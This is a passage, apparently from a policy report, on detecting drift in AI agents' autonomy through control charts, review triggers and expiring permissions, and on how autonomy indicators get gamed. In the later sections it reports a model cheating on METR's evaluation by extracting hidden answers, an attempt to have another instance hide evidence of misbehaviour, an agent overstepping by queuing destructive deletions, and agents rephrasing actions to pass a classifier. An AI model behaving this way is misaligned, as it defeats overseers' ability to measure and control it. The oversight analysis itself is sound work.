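| 3 | 26.9% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
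| 4 | 27.2% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 27.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 27.8% | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 28.1% | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 29.3% | 3.3 | 14.5 | 0.75 |

The cumulative sum passes 5 in week 7, when the share is 28.1%. The share reaches the three-sigma line of 29% in week 10 and first exceeds it in week 11. A three-sigma rule that compares each week with the previous four never triggers an alarm, because it requires a gap of three points and the gap stays at 0.75. The share would have to rise by more than 1.2 points a week to trigger it.

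The cumulative sum can't fully correct for a moving baseline. Calculated against the previous four weeks, it would not pass 5 until week 23, when the share would be 32.9%. If the share rose by 0.2 points a week or less, the sum would never pass 5, because the gap between the share and the baseline would never exceed the weekly allowance.

Real data vary, so the alarm could come some weeks earlier or later than in the table. The textbook chapter gives average waiting times for an indicator that jumps once and stays at its new level. After a jump of one standard deviation, the three-sigma chart takes about 44 observations to signal and the cumulative sum about 10. After a jump of three standard deviations, the three-sigma chart is slightly faster, taking 2.0 observations rather than 2.6. Zwetsloot and colleagues support running a three-sigma chart alongside a cumulative sum or a similar chart.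 For autonomy, the three-sigma chart would catch most large changes of default, and the cumulative sum would catch gradual changes in habits.

The cumulative sum also helps date the start of a change. In the table, S was last at zero in week 1, so a reviewer would look at what changed around then rather than in week 7.

### How many false alarms to accept

A stable indicator will sometimes cross an alarm line by chance. If its values follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in 370 points on a three-sigma chart, according to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*. On a cumulative sum chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5, it happens about once in 465 points on average. Both figures count alarms in either direction, so a company that responds only to rises would have about half as many false alarms.

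A three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about once every 370 points on average, which is about every seven years for one indicator measured weekly. But six counts, each split by three permission modes and two groups of users, make 36 series. Charting all of them would give a false alarm about every ten weeks, or every ten days with daily data. The staff who investigate would then start dismissing alarms without checking them, much like users who approve every permission prompt. A better plan is to set alarms on two or three headline indicators and use the detailed series to investigate when one goes off.

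Zwetsloot and colleagues advise choosing the false-alarm rate by weighing the consequences of false alarms against those of missed detections. They mention a project monitoring mosquitoes linked to dengue fever that allowed one false alarm in ten years, which is one per ten data points for yearly data or one per 120 for monthly data. A company could decide how many needless reviews a year it is willing to accept, then set h to match.

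These calculations assume that the company knows the true baseline and standard deviation. If it estimates them from a few weeks of data, the real false-alarm rate is uncertain, and Zwetsloot and colleagues say that removing this uncertainty generally takes impractically large samples.

A monitor can raise far more false alarms than intended if its alarm level is set using samples of a different size from those it will compare. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a monitor for banks' AI agents that compares an agent's recent written reasoning with a baseline certified by people. In their simulation, the baseline for the riskiest agents came from 500 runs, and each check used the latest 100. When they set the alarm level by comparing two halves of the 500 runs, about 90% of unchanged agents crossed it, although the target was 5%. The halves were larger than the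 100-run samples and therefore varied less. Setting the level with samples of the same sizes as those used in the checks fixed the problem. The simulation used artificial data and a large, sudden change in the drifting agents, so it doesn't test how well the monitor would detect a slow change.

The same mistake is easy to make with a share of sessions. If weekly values vary independently by one point, 13-week averages vary by only about 0.28 points. A company that calculated its limits from quarterly averages but plotted weekly values would see a stable indicator fall outside the limits in about four weeks out of ten.

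### Seasons and a growing user base

Use varies with weekends and holidays, so analysts should plot whole weeks and avoid unusual periods when setting a baseline. A baseline from mid-January 2026, when the longest Claude Code turns peaked, could have hidden a later rise.

Neighbouring weeks also resemble each other because many of the same people use the product in both. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that this similarity can cause many false alarms. The usual remedy is to fit a statistical model that predicts each week's value and then plot the prediction errors. But this can bring back the problem of a moving baseline. In the example above, a model that predicts each week mainly from the one before would be off by only about 0.3 points a week, and its errors would look like ordinary variation.

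If a company calculates its limits only from sampling error (the chance variation in which sessions occur), the limits tighten as the number of sessions grows, which can make alarms too frequent. For a share of 26%, three standard errors are about 1.3 points with 10,000 sessions and 0.13 points with a million. If the share normally varies by a point from week to week, the narrower limits would trigger an alarm in about nine weeks out of ten. The company should instead base its limits on how much the weekly figures varied during the baseline period. It can also raise k so that rises too small to matter in practice do not accumulate.

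User growth can also hide drift, because new users tend to delegate less to coding agents. In another invented example, established users account for 40% of sessions and fully auto-approve 35% of them, while new users account for the rest and fully auto-approve 20%, so the overall auto-approval rate is 26%. A year later, established users fully auto-approve 41% of their sessions. New users still auto-approve 20%, but they now account for 71% of all sessions, so the overall rate is still about 26%.

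Applying the new rates to the old 40/60 mix gives 28.4%, which would trigger the cumulative-sum alarm within a few weeks. But this fixed-mix figure leaves out any rise caused by newcomers becoming established users, so the company should plot it next to the overall share. After an alarm, the company should work out how much of the trend comes from changes in the user mix and how much from changes in behaviour.

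### Moving the baseline after a decided change

When a company deliberately changes a default, the indicator should jump. If the baseline doesn't change too, the alarm goes off every week and stops being useful. The company therefore has to set a new baseline, and how it does so determines whether it can still detect unplanned drift.

After a release, the new baseline should be the level the company predicted, not the level it observed. Suppose a team expects a new default to raise the share of sessions on full auto-approval from 26% to 32%, and the share settles at 35%. If the baseline is 32%, the extra three points push the cumulative sum past its review threshold in the third week, and somebody has to explain them. Setting the baseline at 35% would hide the extra rise. Using the predicted level only works if the team writes down its prediction before the release.

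Resetting the baseline after every release would hide gradual drift. In the table, the cumulative sum was 3.5 in week 6. If the company released a new version every six weeks, and each time reset the sum to zero and took the current share as the new baseline, the alarm would never go off, even though the share would rise by about 1.8 points per release, or almost 16 points a year.

When an agent's underlying model changes, Narayanan and Nagaraj's framework suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and requires a new one before the agent can return to work. This suits their measure, because a new model may phrase its reasoning differently and make comparison with the old baseline meaningless. But an action taken without a person's approval means the same thing under either model, so the old baseline for autonomy is still valid.

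A company therefore needs two baselines. The working baseline, used in the charts, goes up by the predicted amount each time the company decides to increase autonomy. The original baseline never changes, and the total rise above it has its own review trigger. Without that trigger, a long series of modest, well-documented decisions could add up to a change that nobody approved as a whole.

### Four kinds of trigger

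| Trigger | Invented example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute level | More than 35% of sessions on full auto-approval | Any rise that stops below 35% |
| Rate of change | A rise of more than 3 points in 13 weeks | A steady rise of 0.2 points a week |
| Reversibility | Unapproved actions that can't be undone double | More unapproved work of other kinds |
| Expiry | A broad permission lapses after 90 days unless renewed | Anything that changes between renewal dates |

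An absolute level is the easiest to explain and doesn't depend on a statistical model, but it can be slow. In the running example, the share wouldn't exceed 35% until week 31, while the cumulative sum would trigger a review in week 7. Somebody also has to set a new level after the first review. If each review raised it to just above the current share, the level would become another moving baseline.

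A rate trigger can be set without agreeing on how much autonomy is too much, but it misses any rise slower than its limit. A rise of 0.2 points a week adds up to 2.6 points over 13 weeks, which is below the three-point limit, but to more than ten points over a year. The cumulative sum against a fixed baseline detects these slow rises, because any lasting rise larger than the allowance k will eventually push the sum above h.

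Both kinds of trigger give a file search and a bank transfer equal weight. Narayanan and Nagaraj score agents partly by their tools, with weights of 0.5 for reading internal data, 1 for reading external data, 2.5 for changes that people can reverse and 5 for changes they can't. The researchers chose these weights themselves and apply them to the tools an agent has, whether or not it uses them. A company could apply similar weights to the actions that ran without approval.

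A weighted total can still hide the most important change. Suppose 1,000 unapproved actions consist of 900 internal reads, 90 reversible changes and 10 irreversible ones, for a weighted total of 725. If the next release has 880 reads, 90 reversible changes and 30 irreversible ones, the total rises only 12%, to 815, although irreversible actions have tripled. A separate trigger for irreversible actions would catch this increase, and it can be stricter than the others because these actions are rare.

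### Permissions that expire

An expiry date triggers a review even if no indicator has changed. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a table in which a company's security team records what its AI agents may do. Each row covers one workflow, such as removing phishing emails from staff mailboxes, and sets the agent's level of autonomy for each kind of action, since the agent can read mailboxes safely but might permanently delete a legitimate message. The row also names the person who answers for the agent's actions, the point where a person can approve or undo them, and the harm that remains possible. The last column lists the events that reopen the decision and the date when the row expires. If nobody renews an expired grant of high autonomy, the agent drops to a level where it acts only after a person approves.

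If permissions have an expiry date, a product's autonomy decreases when nobody acts. Under most permission systems, a grant stays in force until somebody removes it, so autonomy persists or accumulates through neglect.

Zeltser wrote the matrix for security teams, but a developer could apply the same idea to users' standing rules, such as those that let Claude Code run some shell commands without a prompt. If each rule expired after 90 days, the share of users with a rule would reflect only choices made in the past 90 days.

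Renewal adds another prompt to a system in which people already approve 97% of prompts. If it took one click, people would probably approve it just as automatically. A better renewal request would list what the rule had allowed since the last renewal, such as 400 Python commands, 12 of which changed files outside the project, and would appear once a quarter instead of several times an hour. Users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, which suggests they would read a short summary more carefully, but nobody appears to have tested this for renewals.

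A developer could also put an expiry date on its own decisions, such as a more autonomous default. If the date passes without a renewal, the default would stay, but the company could not loosen any other permission until it completes the renewal. This is more credible than reverting the default, which would disrupt millions of users so much that the company would always renew the decision to avoid it.

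### What a review must decide, and who answers

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend planning in advance how to respond to an alarm. Some factories stop the process and investigate. Where stopping isn't possible, staff may only watch the process more closely. A company usually can't stop a popular AI product, so its plan has to cover what it will do while the product keeps running.

The review should answer these questions in order:

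1. Is the rise real? The analysts rule out a new classifier, a changed definition or a logging fault, for example by running an old sample through the new method.
2. When did it begin, and what changed around then?
3. How much of it did the company decide on and predict? The analysts compare the rise with the dated records.
4. Will the company accept the remaining rise, limit it or reverse it?
5. What are the new baseline and trigger, and when will somebody check whether the decision worked?

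A team under pressure is most likely to skip the fourth question, which is how to respond to the rise. Accepting the rise means recording the level the company now considers acceptable and why. Limiting it could mean narrowing broad permission rules or requiring approval only for irreversible actions. Reversing it usually means restoring an earlier default, though that won't remove rules users have already written. The company may also wait for more data, but it should then set a date for deciding.

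Accepting a rise doesn't make it planned after the fact, but it does give the next review something to compare with.

Deadlines matter because a second change may arrive before anyone has explained the first. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's two-stage process, a person responds to a small exceedance by examining a sample of the agent's recent reasoning. They take the agent out of service if an exceedance is more than 1.5 times the alarm level, or if nobody resolves a small one within two, five or 14 days, depending on the agent's risk. For a consumer product, the next release is a natural deadline. If the review isn't finished by then, the company could ship the release but leave out any change that reduces human approval.

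Responsibility should rest with a named person who has the power to change the default. For a single product, this is probably its head. But product heads often have growth targets and may welcome more autonomous use, so someone without those targets should countersign. Narayanan and Nagaraj have a comparable rule for banks, in which the business owner rates the harm an agent could cause and the chief risk officer countersigns. The pooled share of delegated sessions across all products needs a separate owner, because no single product team can see it.

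### Why nobody has published an agreed level

Several AI developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and assess them mostly in tests before release. No developer appears to have published a trigger for reviewing autonomy in use, whether a share of unapproved actions, a run length or a rate of change. Some may have such triggers internally.

The closest public rules to a review trigger apply to individual sessions. For example, Claude Code's auto mode automatically goes back to asking the user once blocked actions reach a fixed limit. That limit can't detect a trend across millions of sessions. Anthropic cited the spread of users' permission rules as a reason for changing the default in August, but it didn't say what level would have prompted an earlier review.

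Companies have no agreed level partly because they don't measure the same thing. A limit of 30% means little if one company counts sessions, another counts actions, and a third treats an automated check as approval. Process control can't supply the number either, because its methods show when an indicator has changed, but people still have to judge when the change matters. ISO's *Control charts* (2021), an international standard for cumulative sums, describes how to set up an alarm, and other guidance explains how to choose a false-alarm rate.

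That judgement requires knowing how harm varies with autonomy, and the evidence is thin. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions suggests that serious harm is less common in auto mode than under manual approval. If so, a company that treated every rise in auto mode use as a rise in danger would set its trigger in the wrong place. The acceptable level of autonomy also depends on the work. An agent that tidies a test folder needs less supervision than one that pays invoices, so a single limit for a general-purpose product would be too strict for some users and too loose for others.

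Many customers have no recorded baseline of their own. Zeltser cites a 2026 survey by the security training company SANS in which 39% of organisations said their use of generative AI for security tasks was informal, with no policy. Developers also have commercial reasons not to commit to a public trigger, because it could force a review of a feature that sells well. Teams might also learn to keep the indicator just below the trigger.

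## How the indicators can be gamed or lose their meaning

Once an indicator can trigger a review, people have a reason to manage the number itself. For example, a team that must explain itself when 35% of sessions run on full auto-approval has a reason to keep the share just below that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the familiar form of Goodhart's law, which describes this problem: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control, which can happen even if nobody cheats.

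### Four ways an indicator fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a proxy can stop reflecting the goal it stands in for. Here the goal is to know how autonomous a product is, and the proxy is the indicator.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the best value also selects for error. Suppose a company tests ten designs of a permission dialog and releases the one with the smallest share of unapproved actions. If chance affects the results as much as the real differences between designs do, about half of the winner's lead over the average design will disappear after release. The share of unapproved actions is then higher than the team predicted, which looks like unplanned drift. Longer tests reduce the error but can't remove it.

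The extremal variant occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones. An agent that runs for 20 minutes has probably done more than one that runs for two, but some of the longest turns among Jellyfish's customers consisted mostly of waiting. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that the effect is weak if the measure's error follows a normal distribution. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Waiting time has no natural limit, so the 99.9th percentile of turn duration could be vulnerable to this, while the median isn't.

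The causal variant occurs when someone changes the proxy directly. A company that sees approval prompts per session falling might make its product prompt users more often. The count would recover, but oversight could weaken. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen.

In the adversarial variant, people with aims of their own respond to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. GitKraken's *Agent Autonomy Score* for software teams creates a similar incentive. The company tells managers that a team in which 70% of developers score below 20 isn't getting deep value from its tools. The score uses a threshold of ten tool calls, so a developer who runs nine-call sessions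 all day scores lower than one who occasionally reaches ten. GitKraken admits that a 50-call session that achieved nothing scores higher than a ten-call session that delivered a feature. A developer under pressure could ask the agent to run one more check, and the score would then exaggerate the rise in autonomy. A team trying to avoid a review would instead push its indicator down.

### Deliberate gaming and innocent change

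The invented figures below show three changes that lower an indicator while the agents do the same work.

| Change | Indicator | Before | After | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent splits an hour's work among six subagents | Turn duration | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | One agent-hour |
| An agent joins its commands in groups of five before asking | Approval prompts | 40 | 8 | 40 commands |
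| 200 delegated sessions move to a new product | Delegated share in the old product | 30% (300 of 1,000) | 12.5% (100 of 800) | 300 delegated sessions in total |

Each change can have a good reason. Subagents finish sooner, joined commands save clicks, and a separate product may suit long tasks better. But a team that wanted to stay below a trigger could make the same changes, and the logs would look the same.

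Splitting work among subagents can also make human involvement look higher than it is. According to Anthropic, the main agent's instruction to a subagent takes the place of the user's message. An analyst counting user messages could therefore include some that no person wrote.

Bundling actions into one approval request is hard to judge because it can make review better or worse. Auto mode's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, which makes sense when judging danger, since the harm may come from the combination. A person who sees five commands on one line may miss one of them. But users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, so one well-presented bundle could receive more scrutiny than forty separate prompts.

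Staff can move work out of a measured product just by switching tabs. Companies that use Claude's desktop app can export records of Cowork sessions, but according to Anthropic's monitoring guide, the export settings don't cover sessions in the app's Code tab. An administrator who watched only the Cowork export would see a move to the Code tab as a drop in delegated work.

To judge whether a change was deliberate, a reviewer can check whether it came soon after the company adopted the indicator and whether it had any benefit besides a better number. Values that cluster just below a trigger are stronger evidence of intent. For example, if the trigger counts turns longer than 30 minutes and many turns begin to end at 29, an innocent explanation is unlikely. The company should correct the indicator without waiting for proof of intent, because the indicator misleads readers whether or not the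 change was deliberate.

### Definitions that decide the figure

A company can also change a reported figure, without changing the product or anyone's behaviour, by choosing a different definition of a term such as "agent". For its February 2026 study, Anthropic counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions as an agent. Lassiter and Bent quote another definition from the same company, under which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A nightly program in which a model files invoices in a fixed order meets the first definition but not the second. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 sessions are nightly runs of this kind with nobody present, and the other 800 meet both definitions, with people supervising half of them. The share of agent sessions that are unsupervised is then 60% under the broad definition and 50% under the narrow one.

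A per-turn figure can depend on whether a message from another agent counts as the start of a new turn, as in the five research runs described earlier. Cowork's records tag each model request and tool call with the user prompt that triggered it. Adding up all the work that followed one prompt should make the result less sensitive to how turns are defined.

A measure of human involvement can be misleading if it counts safeguards as supervision. In Anthropic's February study, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Safeguards include restricted permissions, which work without human supervision. Both figures are legitimate, but a company that presented the 80% as its rate of human supervision would overstate that rate by seven points.

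Confirmation is the hardest term to define, because the software can record a decision whether or not a person made it. Claude Code's records mark each tool call as accepted or rejected and give a source for the decision. Anthropic's documentation lists sources that include several kinds of user decision, the configuration, and hooks, which are scripts that a customer adds. In Cowork, an approval by auto mode's classifier also carries the source "config". Only newer versions of the desktop app send the separate field that identifies the classifier's verdict, so an analyst with records from older versions could not use it to distinguish the classifier's approvals from those that a setting produced.

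The share of confirmed actions can vary eightfold depending on what counts as confirmation. Suppose a log contains 1,000 actions. People approved 100 individually, 300 ran under a standing approval a user had given earlier, a classifier approved 400, and 200 ran with no check. The share is 10% if only individual approvals count, 40% if standing approvals count too, and 80% if the classifier's approvals also count.

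### When software approves in place of a person

Anthropic argues that the classifier improves on the oversight it replaces. It calls the classifier "a substitute for a human approver" and compares it with users, who approve nearly everything. By that standard, the classifier did far better in the planted-command test. It doesn't read the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. In one of the examples Anthropic gives from its own staff's work, Claude tried to shut down processes in roughly two thousand pods, which are units of software running on a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

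Anthropic's engineers themselves raise the objection that a typical, tired user is the wrong standard. An early version of the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. For someone who carefully approves every action by hand, they call the switch to the classifier "arguably a regression". With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also can't show how people would have done on the same actions, because it includes some that an employee refused at the time and so partly consists of cases in which human review worked.

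The kind of mistake matters as much as the rate. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force push, which the request doesn't mention. A user who read the approval prompt would know whether they had meant that. The classifier may be better than the user at noticing dangerous commands but worse at judging what the user wants.

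Automated approval also leaves people less informed. A user who refuses a prompt learns what the agent tried to do. When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the explanation normally goes to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. Cursor designed its automated reviewer the same way because it didn't want the reviewer to become "another approval prompt generator". Users can still interrupt, and Claude Code asks them to decide after repeated blocks, but they may hear about fewer of the actions the agent tried to take.

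Automated approval can therefore improve protection against harm while reducing human control. In the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the user moves from approver towards observer. An indicator of drift should record this as a rise in autonomy even if the product has become safer, because a person makes fewer of the decisions. The separate category recommended earlier for automated checks should be reported alongside evidence of how many dangerous actions the classifier misses. Counting the classifier's approvals as human confirmations would make the indicator useless, since a classifier that approved everything would raise the confirmed share to 100%.

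Automated checks in different products aren't equivalent either. Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, because whether a command that runs a script is safe can depend on what the script contains. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which protects it from hostile text in files but gives it less information when the agent runs a script it didn't write.

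### One model, three time horizons

The largest published example in which a counting rule decided the result concerns ability, not autonomy. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

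| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same test runs. The rule for handling disputed attempts also affects the model's rank. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. Leaving out the disputed attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

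Indicators of autonomy involve similar choices, such as whether to count a session the user abandoned as delegated, or a question a timer skipped as answered. The safest approach is to publish the result under each plausible rule, as METR did. If the results all rise at a similar rate, readers can trust the trend even if they dispute the level.

METR also explains why fewer visible problems can be a bad sign. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If later models misbehaved much less often, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Similarly, a fall in the number of actions a classifier blocks may mean that the agent oversteps less, or that it now phrases the same actions in ways the classifier accepts.

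### Remedies and their costs

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reviews ways to make measures harder to game, nearly all of which involve a trade-off. One of the least demanding is "pre-gaming", which means imagining, before adopting a measure, how people could exploit it. A company could ask a few employees to find ways to lower each proposed indicator without reducing autonomy. The exercise takes some staff time and teaches participants how to game the indicators, so they shouldn't come from the team being evaluated.

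Pairing indicators makes gaming harder if the same trick can't improve both. Two pairs described earlier meet this condition, agent-hours with turn duration and the delegated share across all products with the share in each product. Pairing the number of commands with the number of approval prompts does too. Run length and approval prompts are a poor pair because auto mode affects both. Vorwerck quotes an engineer whose agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., which he said only auto mode makes possible. Vorwerck also describes another customer who had fewer permission requests to handle after switching to auto mode. Manheim warns that adding measures achieves little if people can exploit them all in the same way. Each added indicator also has to be checked for loopholes, and readers have to interpret indicators that disagree.

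Versioned definitions protect against changes in method like those in the Anthropic Economic Index. Each definition gets a number and a date, and the company calculates the indicator under both the old and new definitions for a while. This overlap should include at least one product release, because a release may affect the two results differently. Running both roughly doubles the classification work for that period, and the company has to keep the old classifier running, perhaps after it has retired the underlying model.

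Keeping some measures unpublished removes the information people need to game them. A company could publish that a trigger exists but not its exact level. When an organisation limits a measure related to efficiency, people start to treat the limit as a target. Manheim illustrates this known weakness of public limits with a remark by Steven Shorrock about airline crews' duty hours.

Secrecy doesn't last, however. People infer the measure from its consequences, and the first review would reveal roughly where the trigger is. Manheim therefore recommends secret measures mainly for a single use, as with exam questions, but detecting drift requires a measure that stays the same for years. One compromise is to publish the method and keep only the test material secret, for example by replacing the planted dangerous commands each time with new ones of similar difficulty. Outsiders would then have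 less reason to trust the results, because they can't check material they haven't seen. Small differences in difficulty can also look like changes in how closely people are paying attention.

Instead of one percentage, a company could publish the number of actions that ran by each route, from individual approval to no check at all. Readers could then apply their own definitions and calculate all three shares of confirmed actions in the earlier example. These totals reveal little about individuals, but the underlying records reveal more. Even when Cowork's export leaves out the text of conversations, it includes the paths of the folders that users connect and, for customers who buy directly from Anthropic, users' email addresses. Companies may also consider the totals commercially sensitive, and breaking them down into very small groups could identify a customer.

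Outside re-computation goes further by having someone else apply the definition to the records. It can catch errors and convenient choices that published totals hide, such as counting classifier approvals in a category without disclosing it. But it requires access to private data, which usually comes with conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead it to change any of its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. An outside analyst working under similar terms could find that a company's figures were wrong and be unable to publish that finding.

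## Who could track the indicators

No single body is well placed to calculate the indicators, check them and publish the results. Developers, independent indexes, public institutes, business customers and outside evaluators could each do part of the work. They differ in what they can see, what they want, how much of the market they cover and whom they can compel to provide data.

| Body | What it can see | What it wants | Coverage | What it can compel |
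|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its products' logs and its own decisions | More use, and a reputation for safety | Its own products, but little of what customers build | Its own teams |
| Independent index | Public documents and the product itself | More openness from developers | Dozens of agents from many developers | Nothing |
| Public institute | Public tools, and models that developers share | Early warning for government | Many developers, mostly programmers' tools | Usually nothing, though regulators can demand data |
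| Business customer | Its own staff's use of every vendor's agents | Productive staff and few accidents | One organisation | Its staff's settings |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Continued access, and credibility | One or a few developers | Nothing beyond its contract |

### Developers and the agents their customers build

An AI developer can follow a session from the first instruction to the last action, and its staff know which decisions they wrote down. For its study of Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, a sample more than twenty times the size of the public collection that Baumann and colleagues built. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, which is too few to show how anyone's habits changed, but Anthropic's full logs could show this.

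Developers know much less about the agents that customers build on their models. Anthropic can't reliably group API requests into sessions, so forty tool calls could be one agent working all night or forty short jobs. To protect privacy, its method also leaves out any group of similar actions that comes from too few customers, which would hide a single customer with an unusually autonomous agent. If an agent splits its requests between Claude and a rival's model, neither company has a record of the whole session.

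Anthropic wants the industry to develop a privacy-preserving way to link requests. One simple method would be for the customer's software to attach the same random number to every request in a run. The developer could then measure run length without learning who was behind it. But customers would have little reason to add the number unless they got something in return, such as a free report on their own agents.

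Even a developer can't see everything its own product does. For a time, Anthropic started scripted runs with telemetry turned off in auto mode. Such runs send the company few usage records, so probably only the customers could have counted how many of those actions ran without a person.

Developers also have money at stake. Where customers pay by the token, longer runs and more parallel agents bring in more revenue. On a flat subscription, heavy use costs the company more, though it helps sell larger plans. Published figures could be biased upward if a company advertises long unattended runs, or downward if it faces a review. Anthropic says its data exist because it chose to build the infrastructure to collect them, so it could choose to stop collecting them.

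### The AI Agent Index

Researchers who compile independent indexes don't profit from longer runs, but they depend on what developers publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) was the first public database of deployed agents and covered 67 of them. It found plenty of information about what the agents could do but little about safety. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), recorded more about each of a smaller set of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

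The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Most of the gaps were in the eight fields on safety and evaluation, where 135 of 240 entries (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% elsewhere. For business platforms, 66% of the safety entries were empty. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

Five fields matter most for drift:

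- the agent's level of autonomy, on the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang
- the actions that need a user's approval
- how users can follow what the agent does
- how they can stop it
- what usage statistics they get

If the index recorded these the same way every year, it would give a rough picture of how permissions change across the market. The two editions so far can't be compared this way. Only nine fields carried over unchanged. Staufer and colleagues derived another 16 from older fields, added 16 new ones and dropped eight. They also changed the rules for which agents qualify. The first edition appeared months before Feng, McDonald and Zhang published their scale, so it can't contain levels from that scale. Comparing empty fields would mix changes in what developers disclose with changes in what the researchers looked for.

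Even with stable fields, the index would be an imperfect measure of drift. An agent must reach at least level 2 to qualify, so a product that fell to level 1 would leave the index instead of lowering its average. The index also gives each product a range of levels, so use of Claude Code, listed as 1 to 4, could move from mostly level 1 to mostly level 4 without changing its entry. The index leaves out agents that do only coding, including GitHub Copilot.

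A yearly snapshot is also slow to capture changes. The entry for Claude Code describes edits and commands as needing explicit approval, which was the default at the end of 2025. Auto mode then went from preview to default between March and August 2026. The next edition could record the new default, but not the smaller steps that led to it.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and, where they could, from accounts and demos, but ran no experiments. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of 30 sent substantive comments. A developer that publishes nothing only gets an empty entry, while one that publishes a lot gives critics more to work with.

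The index's researchers could reduce this dependence by running the twenty-action audit of default permissions described earlier on each of the 30 products. This would take 600 tests a round, which a small team could manage four times a year. Developers couldn't block the audit by leaving their documentation vague.

### Public institutes and regulators

The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can do some tracking without asking developers for anything, because Stein's study of published agent tools used only public sources. Stein also applied the method to finance in a trial monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities, which the study's summary describes as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The trial tracked servers that let agents carry out transactions and found a concentration of cryptocurrency tools, whose payments may be impossible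 to reverse.

A financial authority can use such data to see that agents are gaining the ability to move money, and roughly where. Stein estimated that about 50% of downloads from one of the two registries came from the United States, 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China. Downloads of one trading server came mainly from Cyprus. Western developers use that registry most, so the estimate probably understates activity elsewhere.

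The trial's data don't show whether any bank uses these servers, or whether a person approves the payments. Stein points out that some regulators already monitor how much critical firms depend on a few language models, and suggests that they also look at which agent tools those firms use. The institute could identify a payment tool that is spreading quickly, and the Bank of England could then ask the banks it supervises whether they use it and how often a payment goes through without a person's approval.

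Elsewhere, public bodies have concentrated on models. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes agreements from August 2024 that gave the institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release for testing and evaluation. Testing a released model doesn't measure how customers use it, but similar agreements could cover usage figures if both sides wanted that. The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models to check whether they comply with the AI Act.

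Other authorities can compel disclosure after something has gone wrong. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. Investigators can obtain internal documents, including records of who decided what, but an investigation produces only one set of documents about the past, and detecting drift requires repeating the same measurement over years.

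### What business customers can see

A business customer can see how its staff use agents from several companies, which no developer can. Its main source is telemetry, such as the records Claude Code can export through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting data from software. The customer can use these records to count how many actions ran under each type of authorization, from individual approval to an automated check.

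In the AI Agent Index, 12 of 30 agents either gave users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. For many business platforms, Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether customers can monitor individual runs.

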